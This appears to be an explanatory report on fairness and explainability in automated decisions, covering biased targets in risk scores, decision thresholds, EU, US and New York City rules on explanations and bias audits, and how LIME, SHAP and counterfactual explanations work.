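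Adding more travelling workers to the records does not solve the problem. Once there are more than 250 of them, most movers in the records repay, so the model approves everybody, which suits neither group. The bank needs a column for the type of work and a model that can combine the two columns. A linear model can't, for the same reason it failed on the growers' repayment schedules.

Pooling also affects medical scores such as SCORE2, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers divided Europe into four regions and adjusted the score to the average risk in each. A score can match a region's average and still be wrong for particular groups within it. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites Dutch studies in which SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

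### Setting the loss and the threshold

A prediction becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold, which depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose the bank gains £200 from a loan that a customer repays and loses £800 on a default. With a repayment chance of p, lending is worthwhile if

200p > 800(1 − p), or p > 80%

Now suppose a reliable applicant whom the bank refuses has to pay £600 more to borrow elsewhere. If the bank counts that cost too, the left side becomes 800p and the threshold falls to 50%. The model and its predictions stay the same, but everyone with a chance of repaying between 50% and 80% now gets a loan. If one group has more people in that range, the choice of whose losses to count affects that group most.

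A threshold that suits one place may be wrong in another. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, draws on data from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. A score that meant a 20% risk in the original data might mean about 2% there, so a court using the standard threshold will detain too many people.

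### Should anyone predict these outcomes at all?

Wang and colleagues think such failures are too regular to be accidents. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then using the prediction to make a decision about them. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight for detailed study. They raise seven objections to the practice, including wrong targets and unrepresentative data, and argue that technical changes cannot easily resolve any of them.

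One objection is that a good prediction may not point to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of poor marks or a planned move to another city, and tutoring would help only with poor marks. Another objection is that people's lives are hard to predict. COMPAS can use 137 pieces of information, but a simple model using two did about as well. Epic, a healthcare technology company, advertised an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning tool, but a later study measured 0.63.

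They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless the developer can answer every objection. Their alternatives include a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard and eligibility rules based on broad categories. Sometimes they would change the intervention, for example by helping defendants get to court instead of detaining those likely to miss a hearing.

They find at least partial evidence for each of their seven objections in all eight cases, but for Velogica, a life insurance score, the evidence for all seven is only partial or circumstantial. They chose the cases for their importance and reach, so the study can't establish how often prediction works well. They accept that decisions with higher stakes need more justification, and would ask for less from a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday.

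Deciding whom to help usually requires knowing what the help would change. Defenders of prediction reply that some decisions need only a forecast. Kleinberg and others, cited by Wang and colleagues, give the example of taking an umbrella, which requires no theory of how umbrellas affect rain. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem like this.

Measured benefits provide a stronger reply. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They call each one a "free lunch", with large benefits at no net public cost, but still recommend more development and careful evaluation rather than automatic expansion. The care-management study also supports a partial defence, since a model with a better target would have selected more of the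 sickest patients than the doctors did.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, examines the narrower worry that an arbitrary choice between models decides people's futures. It finds no such effect but notes that this doesn't answer the broader critique, because both models may have learned from the same history of disadvantage.

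Comparing prediction with another use of the money makes the dispute easier to settle. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) made this comparison in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* for programmes that look for the people in greatest need. They measured the share of those people whom a programme finds, and divided the gain from checking more people by the gain from predicting better. Their basic model assumes that outcomes and errors follow bell curves.

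Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of the population and can check 20% of people, using a model that explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. According to their formula, it will find 44% of them. A model that explains 45% of the variation would raise this to 54%, while checking 40% of people with the original model would raise it to 69%. The second gain is about 2.4 times the first, so the extra checks are the better investment unless they cost more than about 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

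Records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers showed a similar pattern, although they don't satisfy the model's assumptions. Better prediction helped most when the existing model explained almost nothing or almost everything. The comparison assumes that checking someone who doesn't need help does no harm, so it doesn't apply to fraud investigations or detention.

Sometimes it may be better not to rank individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and others that compares choosing individuals with choosing whole units. In this model, choosing individuals did better only when inequality between units was low and the budget was high. It therefore seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on developers, provided they can meet it by showing that their model does more good than a wider programme or a simpler rule.

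### Why explaining the inputs leaves the target unexamined

If a doctor had asked why a patient's care-management score was high, a feature attribution might have shown that last year's costs raised it most, followed by a diagnosis of diabetes. That could have been entirely accurate, but it would not have shown the gap between cost and illness, because a feature attribution divides the prediction among the inputs and that gap is not part of the prediction. Race would not have appeared either, because it was not one of the inputs.

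A list of reasons for one score can't show whether a model predicts cost or illness, because sick people tend to cost more to treat and past costs are therefore a sensible input for either prediction. An alert doctor might still have wondered why past costs counted for so much.

A simpler model has the same limitation. FICO, the US credit-scoring company, found that complex models did only slightly better than simple ones and chose the simple ones because people could interpret them. Wang and colleagues point out that traditional credit scores still have problems. Similarly, the Rockefeller Foundation says that demands for explainable models rarely address data standards.

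Some guidance addresses the target directly. The ICO tells organisations to examine whether their target variable is valid, and *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) offers questions about whether the predictive task is legitimate. Answering them requires a measure of the aim other than the target variable. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with diagnoses and blood tests, and the manufacturer could repeat the check on its own records without explaining any of the scores.

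## What do explainability rules require, and what have they achieved?

Few laws require a hospital to compare its risk scores with its patients' illnesses, though it can do so voluntarily. Laws on automated decisions usually require an organisation either to explain a model or to check it for unequal effects on groups, and an organisation can do one without the other. In 2026 the EU postponed its main duty to check for bias, a US agency deleted a rule that had encouraged lenders to check, and Colorado repealed a duty to prevent discrimination before anyone had to comply.

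This is how the main rules stand on 6 December 2026.

| Rule | Who must explain what to whom | When | Is a bias test compulsory? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisation to the person affected: how it used their data in an automated decision | On request, normally within a month | No explicit duty | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | No explanation to those affected | During development | Yes, of the data | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
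| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developer to the organisation using the system: how to interpret its output | On supplying the system | No, but instructions must give results for groups "when appropriate" | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developer must let human overseers understand and override the system | During use | No | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system to the person affected: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision | No | Start date unclear |
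| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to refused applicant: the main reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application, or on later request | No | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Businesses to consumers: the use of automated tools in major decisions | The attorney general's rules will clarify the disclosures | No general duty to prevent discrimination | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employer to candidates: that it uses a tool, and what the tool assesses | Before using it | Yes, every year | In force |

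### Explaining a refusal under EU privacy law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can generally ask for human review and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether that meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the decision in the person's own case.

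The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, answered much of this in February 2025, in a case summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too low. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to explain the logic of its assessment. The court enforcing that decision didn't know what to make the company do, so it asked the EU court.

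The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. For example, approval on the bank's scorecard requires four points, and an applicant with a good income and one missed payment scores three. The bank could tell them that a year without missed payments would have raised their score to five.

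Companies cannot refuse access just by citing trade secrets. They must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when a trade secret is at stake. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies the Austrian provision as section 4(6) of the country's data protection act. Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about it.

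The explanation must describe what the company actually did, so a plausible but false one would break the law. But the Court set no technical test for telling true explanations from false ones, and a customer who sees only one explanation is unlikely to notice if it is false.

The right also does not cover other people's results, so Dun & Bradstreet would not have to tell the customer how often it rates women or immigrants too low. A recital in the GDPR's preamble says organisations should use suitable statistical procedures and prevent discriminatory effects, but recitals only guide the interpretation of a law and create no duties by themselves.

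These rights could still change. The European Commission's November 2025 package proposed other amendments to EU digital law alongside the changes to the AI Act. The security company usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* forecasts agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027.

### Four articles of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, education and creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the Act, a provider is an organisation that develops a system, and a deployer is one that uses it.

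Article 10, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". In the care-management case, that would have meant writing down that costs represented medical need. Writing this down would not have made it true, but somebody might then have questioned it.

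Bell and Sagun's experiments showed that a check of the data can miss gaps between groups that arise in training. Article 10 of the Act, as worded, is about the datasets, but the separate duty in Article 9 to manage risks to fundamental rights may require a provider to look for such gaps.

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It is the only place where the Act brings explanation and bias together, because the instructions for use must include any information that helps explain the output and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups. A bank that bought a scoring system could learn from the instructions that the system makes more mistakes about growers than about other applicants.

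Under Article 14, providers must design systems so that human overseers can understand each system's limits, avoid over-relying on it, and override it. Finding out whether overseers then make fairer decisions requires experiments.

Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. But it covers only the high-risk uses in Annex III, excluding critical infrastructure, and does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that, for reasons like these, Article 86 may have limited practical impact alongside the GDPR.

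### What the EU postponed

None of the duties in Articles 10, 13 and 14 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for the products in Annex I is now 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that most of the other rules have applied since August 2026, including those on labelling synthetic content, which do not tell people why an automated system rejected them.

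Even in December 2027, many systems will fall outside the duties. For example, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to a recruitment system first sold in November 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, and the company can keep selling copies of the same model. A private employer could therefore use an unchanged system indefinitely, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

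It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus kept August 2026 as the general starting date except for provisions with their own dates, and Article 86 has none. On that reading, a refused job applicant can already demand an explanation. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It seems more likely that the right has no practical effect before then, but the text does not clearly support either reading, and a court may have to decide. The exemption for older systems also appears to cover the organisations using them, which would leave some applicants without this right for years.

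Testing a model for ethnic bias usually requires knowing people's ethnicity, which EU law treats as sensitive data. A new Article 4a, which took effect in 2026, lets providers and deployers of any AI system process such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from third parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

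The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. For everyone else, including deployers of high-risk systems, Article 4a "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. A European bank may therefore now use ethnicity data to test its lending model under strict conditions, but it faces no penalty under the AI Act if it never tests for bias.

### US lenders must give reasons

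US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race and sex. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants an adverse-action notice, which must either state the specific main reasons or explain how to get them.

The notice can be much shorter than the explanation the EU court had in mind. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough. The bank whose model refused everyone who had recently moved house could send each of them an accurate notice giving that reason, and none would learn that the rule worked badly for travelling workers in particular.

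Until 2026, Regulation B also contained an "effects test", better known as disparate impact. It allowed claims against lenders whose neutral-looking policies disadvantaged a protected group more than others. The lender could answer that the policy met a legitimate business need, and the other side could reply that a less discriminatory policy would have met it as well. The risk of such claims gave lenders a strong reason to measure disparities, though the test did not require them to.

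The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, has now removed the disparate-impact test, which had stood almost unchanged since 1977. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, which lists other changes but none to adverse-action notices. The agency argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act never covered disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that this contradicts 50 years of decisions by Congress, courts and regulators, including the agency itself. Greenberg Traurig thinks it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's interpretation.

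Lenders still face claims under state law. In 2025, a student lender settled with the Massachusetts attorney general, partly over AI models that could have harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Steptoe, a law firm that advises lenders, cites this case in *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* and concludes that the legal risk has moved from federal supervision to the states and private lawsuits.

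Lenders who test for racial gaps usually have to estimate race from names and addresses, because Regulation B generally stops them from asking about an applicant's race outside mortgage lending.

### Colorado kept the disclosures and dropped the duty to prevent bias

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, which covered all high-risk systems and included an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law eliminates that duty.

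The remaining rules cover transparency, documentation and consumers' rights, and apply when an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision about someone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains that Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by the same date to clarify what businesses have to disclose.

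Colorado's general discrimination laws still cover these decisions, so a biased model can still be unlawful. But the 2024 law would have required companies to look for bias in advance. Under the 2026 law, a consumer may have to suspect bias from a disclosure about one decision.

### Standards for explanations and standards for bias

Standards bodies have also kept explainability and bias apart, usually in separate documents. NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Its intended audience should be able to understand these explanations, and they should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The system should also work only within the conditions its designers intended and when it is confident enough.

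NIST's four principles are sensible, and they rightly distinguish an accurate explanation from an accurate decision. But a scorecard that deducts points for living in certain postcodes could satisfy all four. It can give reasons that are true and easy to read, and it can stay within the conditions it was built for. The principles do not require its owner to compare approval rates between ethnic groups.

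NIST dealt with that problem in a separate 2022 report on bias by Schwartz and colleagues. It sorts biases into systemic (from institutions and history), statistical and computational, and human. It warns against treating bias as only a technical matter. Both documents are voluntary guidance.

The international standards also cover explanation and bias in separate documents. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes the aims that different people may have when they ask for an explanation, and methods for meeting those aims. ISO/IEC TR 24027 describes sources of bias and ways of measuring it, including comparisons of selection rates and error rates between groups. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers ways of reducing unwanted bias when models sort cases into classes or predict quantities. A technical report (TR) only provides information, while a technical specification (TS) is a document that an organisation can choose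 to follow. An organisation can follow all of TS 6254 without taking any of the steps in TS 12791 to reduce bias.

European standards will carry more weight, because a company that follows an officially recognised one can presume that it complies with the matching part of the AI Act. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting them in a joint committee. The draft prEN 18229-1 covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, which correspond mainly to Articles 12 to 14. Another draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025), James Davenport, who leads a working group on the committee, quotes the legal requirements that the data standards have to serve, including that data be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

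Those words are hard to turn into something a company can test. For example, a standard can't require equality on every measure when groups repay at different rates, so it must specify which measures to equalise, allow small gaps, or let the company choose. Letting the company choose makes compliance easier but gives outsiders less information.

The European Commission asked the two bodies for the standards in May 2023, but they missed the August 2025 deadline. Although the standards are voluntary, the Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty", and their absence was one of the main reasons for postponing companies' binding duties under the high-risk rules by more than a year.

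### Can lenders' tools give true reasons and find fairer models?

Explainability rules depend on organisations being able to produce good explanations. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) notes that engineers often design explanation methods to help other engineers find and correct problems. Earlier research found disagreement and confusion even among the data scientists who use these methods.

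FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes the most relevant test for lending. FinRegLab, a US research organisation, and Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford applied tools from seven companies, along with several open-source ones, to lending models of varying complexity to see whether the tools could help lenders meet their legal duties.

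*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* assessed explainability tools for fidelity, consistency and usability. Fidelity means that the factors a tool names really drive the model's output. An evaluator can check this by changing the factors named for a refusal and seeing whether the score moves more than when other factors change. Consistency means that the results agree with one another. If one tool attributes a refusal to income and another attributes it to length of residence, at least one of the resulting notices may be misleading. Usability depends on the legal task. For fair lending, the paper defines it as the ability to identify a less discriminatory alternative model.

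Some of the tools identified factors that mattered to the model, but none was best on every test. Automated searches through many possible models produced better combinations of high accuracy and low disparity than the traditional approach of removing factors that seemed to cause a disparity. This makes sense because the variables in lending data overlap. If a lender deletes length of residence, the model can recover much of the same information from rent, address history and type of job. Even when a tool correctly identifies the factor behind a disparity, removing that factor may therefore be a poor remedy.

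The study is good evidence about what such tools can do in careful hands. It measured models in a research setting, not the decisions of lenders before and after they adopted the tools, so it cannot show that adverse-action notices have made lending less biased. The rule change of July 2026 has also weakened one federal reason to search for a fairer model, while the duty to give reasons remains. (Blattner and Spiess have also worked on an economic model of when regulators should demand explanations at all.)

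### New York City tried requiring the test itself

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias each year. Employers must post a summary of the latest audit on their websites, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They must also tell candidates which qualifications the tool assesses and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation.

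The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, well below the four-fifths mark. The law does not require the employer to change or stop using the tool after such a result. The main pressure on the employer comes from publicity and the risk that the figures will support a claim under other laws.

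Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with nothing on its website uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

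Nearly all the audits the students did find reported impact ratios above 0.8. But employers with bad results may be less likely to publish them, so we can't conclude from these audits that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools privately, and 40 of them find a ratio below 0.8. If 15 of the 60 with good results publish, but only one of the 40 with bad results does, the public sees 16 audits, 15 of them with good results.

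Pooled data can also hide a problem. The city's rules allow several employers to rely on one audit of a shared tool under certain conditions. Suppose the employer that selected 30 women and 60 men shares an audit with a larger one that selected 450 of 900 women and 450 of 900 men. The combined rate is 480 in 1,000 for women and 510 in 1,000 for men, which gives a ratio of 0.94. That figure would be correct, but a woman applying to the smaller employer couldn't tell from it that the employer selected women at half the rate of men.

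Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller audited the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement system "ineffective". The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports from the audit that the department reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. The department had received only two complaints in two years, perhaps because candidates rarely see a notice. Complaints are therefore a poor way to find offenders.

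### Nobody knows whether these rules have reduced bias

All of this evidence concerns compliance or what tools can do. Nobody appears to have measured whether the GDPR's right to an explanation, US adverse-action notices or New York's audits have narrowed gaps between groups. Colorado's new law and the postponed parts of the AI Act have no effects to measure yet.

A reasonable study would compare the change in a gap where a rule applies with the change where it doesn't:

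effect = (gap after − gap before, under the rule) − (gap after − gap before, without it)

Suppose the difference in selection rates between men and women falls from 12 to 8 percentage points at employers under a new law, and from 12 to 9 points at similar employers elsewhere. The law's estimated effect is the difference between these two changes, −4 − (−3) = −1 point. A before-and-after comparison of only the employers under the law would give −4 points. The −1 estimate is reliable only if, without the law, the difference in selection rates would have changed by the same amount in both groups of employers.

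The existing laws make that comparison hard. Lenders across the United States have had to send adverse-action notices for about half a century, so there is no obvious group of lenders to compare them with. The GDPR began to apply throughout the EU on one day in 2018, when much else about data changed too. In New York, employers partly decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and those with good results may be more likely to decide that it does.

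The AI Act's exemption for older systems could give researchers a better opportunity to study the new duties' effects after December 2027, because similar systems will be on the market with and without those duties. However, providers know the date in advance and may rush to release the systems that would have the most trouble complying. Researchers would also need outcomes broken down by group, which none of the duties to explain individual decisions will produce.

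### The case for explanations even if bias stays the same

Reducing group disparities was never the only purpose of these rights, so it would be unfair to judge them by that alone. The Austrian customer had a good credit score and wanted to know why a company had refused her a €10 contract, not whether Dun & Bradstreet treated women as well as men. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that people who cannot see the reasons for a decision cannot challenge it, whether it is discriminatory or simply a mistake. Similarly, the Austrian social ministry (Sozialministerium) says in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses, that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

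Suppose a bank's records wrongly show a missed payment, so an applicant scores three instead of five. If the bank gives the missed payment as its reason for refusing the loan, the applicant can show a statement proving the payment was made and get the loan. The explanation helps that applicant even if it doesn't reduce any of the gaps between groups.

Explanations can help people while widening the gap between groups. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 100 applicants in each of two groups because of errors in its records. In group A, 40 have the time and confidence to appeal, but in group B only 10 do. If all the appeals succeed, 50 people are better off and nobody is worse off, yet group B now has 90 wrongful refusals and group A has 60. A rule that relies on individuals to complain will tend to help those most able to do so. This is a reason to help people appeal and to check everyone's records,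 rather than to withhold explanations.

Another argument for explanations is based on dignity. It holds that anyone with power over a person's job, home or credit owes that person reasons, because people can understand reasons, disagree with them and plan around them. Refusing someone without giving reasons treats them as an object to be sorted. On this view, an unexplained refusal wrongs the applicant even if the decision was correct and fair, and even if an explanation would not help them win an appeal.

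The argument is persuasive, but it requires more than many notices provide. A false reason is arguably worse than none, since the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. Even a true reason is of little use if nobody has the authority to reconsider the decision. The GDPR gives people a right to contest the decision and have a human intervene, as well as a right to an explanation, at least for fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act gives only a right to an explanation, so a person who disagrees with a human decision that relied on AI must look for a remedy in other laws.

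Individual complaints can also lead public bodies to check for bias. The amended Article 77 of the AI Act allows bodies that enforce discrimination law to obtain, through the national market surveillance authority, the documentation that the Act requires. An equality body that received several similar complaints from growers could ask how the bank's system performs for growers as a group, which no single grower could find out. This requires a working market surveillance authority in each country, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several member states had not yet appointed theirs when the Omnibus became law.

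## Can explanation methods reveal what a model relies on?

The EU's highest court requires an explanation to describe the procedure a company actually applied. If nobody can read the model directly, the company needs a post hoc method such as LIME, SHAP or counterfactual search. Each is designed to answer a slightly different question, so a bank could apply all three correctly and get three different explanations of the same refusal.

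### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of a single case. For a model that classifies text, it works like this:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
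3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Pick a few words, perhaps ten, and fit a score for each, so that adding up the scores of the words left in a copy comes close to the model's output. The best fit has the smallest weighted sum of squared differences.

The fitted scores are the explanation. For images, the program greys out patches instead of deleting words.

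The size of the neighbourhood can change the result. Suppose a lending model's estimated chance of repayment rises evenly from 40% at an income of £10,000 to 80% at £20,000, and stays at 80% above that. An applicant earns £18,000. For simplicity, we fit a line to the model's estimates at three equally weighted incomes. With £17,000, £18,000 and £19,000, the line rises by 4 percentage points per £1,000. With £10,000, £18,000 and £26,000, it rises by only 2.5, so income looks much less important even though the model is the same.

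Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models restricted to at most ten words per prediction, so they knew which words mattered. LIME identified more than 90% of them. It also exposed a shortcut in a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". Of the training posts containing that word, 99% were in the atheism class. On web pages from other sources, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, while a version trained on cleaned data reached 69.0%. People with no expertise in machine learning improved the faulty classifier by using LIME's explanations to choose words to remove.

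That success depended on the shortcut being made up of separate, readable words. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole image.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The method is based on a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a payoff among the members of a team.

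Suppose someone reveals an applicant's details one at a time. At first, the best guess at the model's output is its average over all applicants. Each new detail moves the guess, until every detail is known and the guess equals the actual output. SHAP credits each input with the movement it produces. The movement can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

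Here φᵢ is the score of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the program's expected output given only the inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, once v is fixed, only this formula meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. An absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, so most tools estimate the scores. One such tool, KernelSHAP, fits a simple model much as LIME does, but with weights that make the result match Shapley's formula.

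An input can score zero even when the model relies on it heavily. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Income therefore scores zero for any applicant with an average income, however large its weight.

### Does group membership matter if the model uses only postcode?

The uniqueness theorem does not specify how to calculate v, and that choice can determine whether a protected characteristic appears to matter. Suppose a model receives an applicant's postcode area and group, each coded 0 or 1, and outputs the postcode value. Postcode and group always match, and 0 and 1 are equally common, so the average output is 0.5. For a person with both inputs at 1, the output is 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

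The model can't run with a missing input, so the program has to fill in any input it is treating as unknown. It can do this independently, by drawing a value from the whole population regardless of the other inputs, or conditionally, by drawing only from people who share the known inputs.

| What the program knows | v, filling in independently | v, filling in conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
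| Postcode = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both = 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of one half. Independent filling gives

postcode = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

group = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Conditional filling gives

postcode = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

group = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

So group membership gets either none of the credit or half of it, for the same person and the same model.

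The example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), in which Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue for independent filling. They say an explanation of a program should show what happens when someone changes one input and leaves the rest alone. Changing the group would do nothing here, so its score should be zero. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional filling, but found it hard to compute and used independent filling as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent filling should have been the definition.

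Independent filling runs the model on people who don't exist, such as someone in group 1 with postcode 0. That is harmless here, but a complicated model can behave oddly on combinations that weren't in its training data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites an argument that independent filling can give incorrect explanations when inputs are highly correlated. The paper proposes a third option, which is to fill in the unknown inputs according to what causes what.

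If landlords' discrimination determines where each group lives, setting group to 1 also sets postcode to 1, so group scores 0.25, all of it an indirect effect through postcode. If a third factor determines both group and postcode, changing group does not change postcode, and group scores zero. This version seems the most informative of the three, but it requires causal knowledge that an auditor may not have.

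These scores are all valid. Independent filling shows that the model doesn't use group as an input, which matters to a regulator checking whether the bank used ethnicity directly. Conditional filling shows that group membership predicts the output, which matters more to a regulator concerned with unequal effects. A tool's report should therefore state which method the tool used. Averaging the outputs by group is enough to find the disparity itself, without either method.

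### The smallest change that would alter the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives a refused applicant a set of different details that would have led to approval. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes how to compute one. The program keeps the model fixed and searches for an imaginary applicant x′ who minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output for the imaginary applicant, y′ is the output wanted, and d is the distance from the real applicant x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. It then repeats the search from other random starting points, which may produce several different answers.

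The suggested distance divides the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation and adds up the results. This deviation measures how widely people usually differ on the input. Suppose it is £5,000 for income and two years for length of residence. If an applicant could get the loan with either £10,000 more income or six more years at the same address, the distances are 2 and 3, and the program reports the income change. If the deviation for residence were four years, that distance would be 1.5, and the program would report the residence change.

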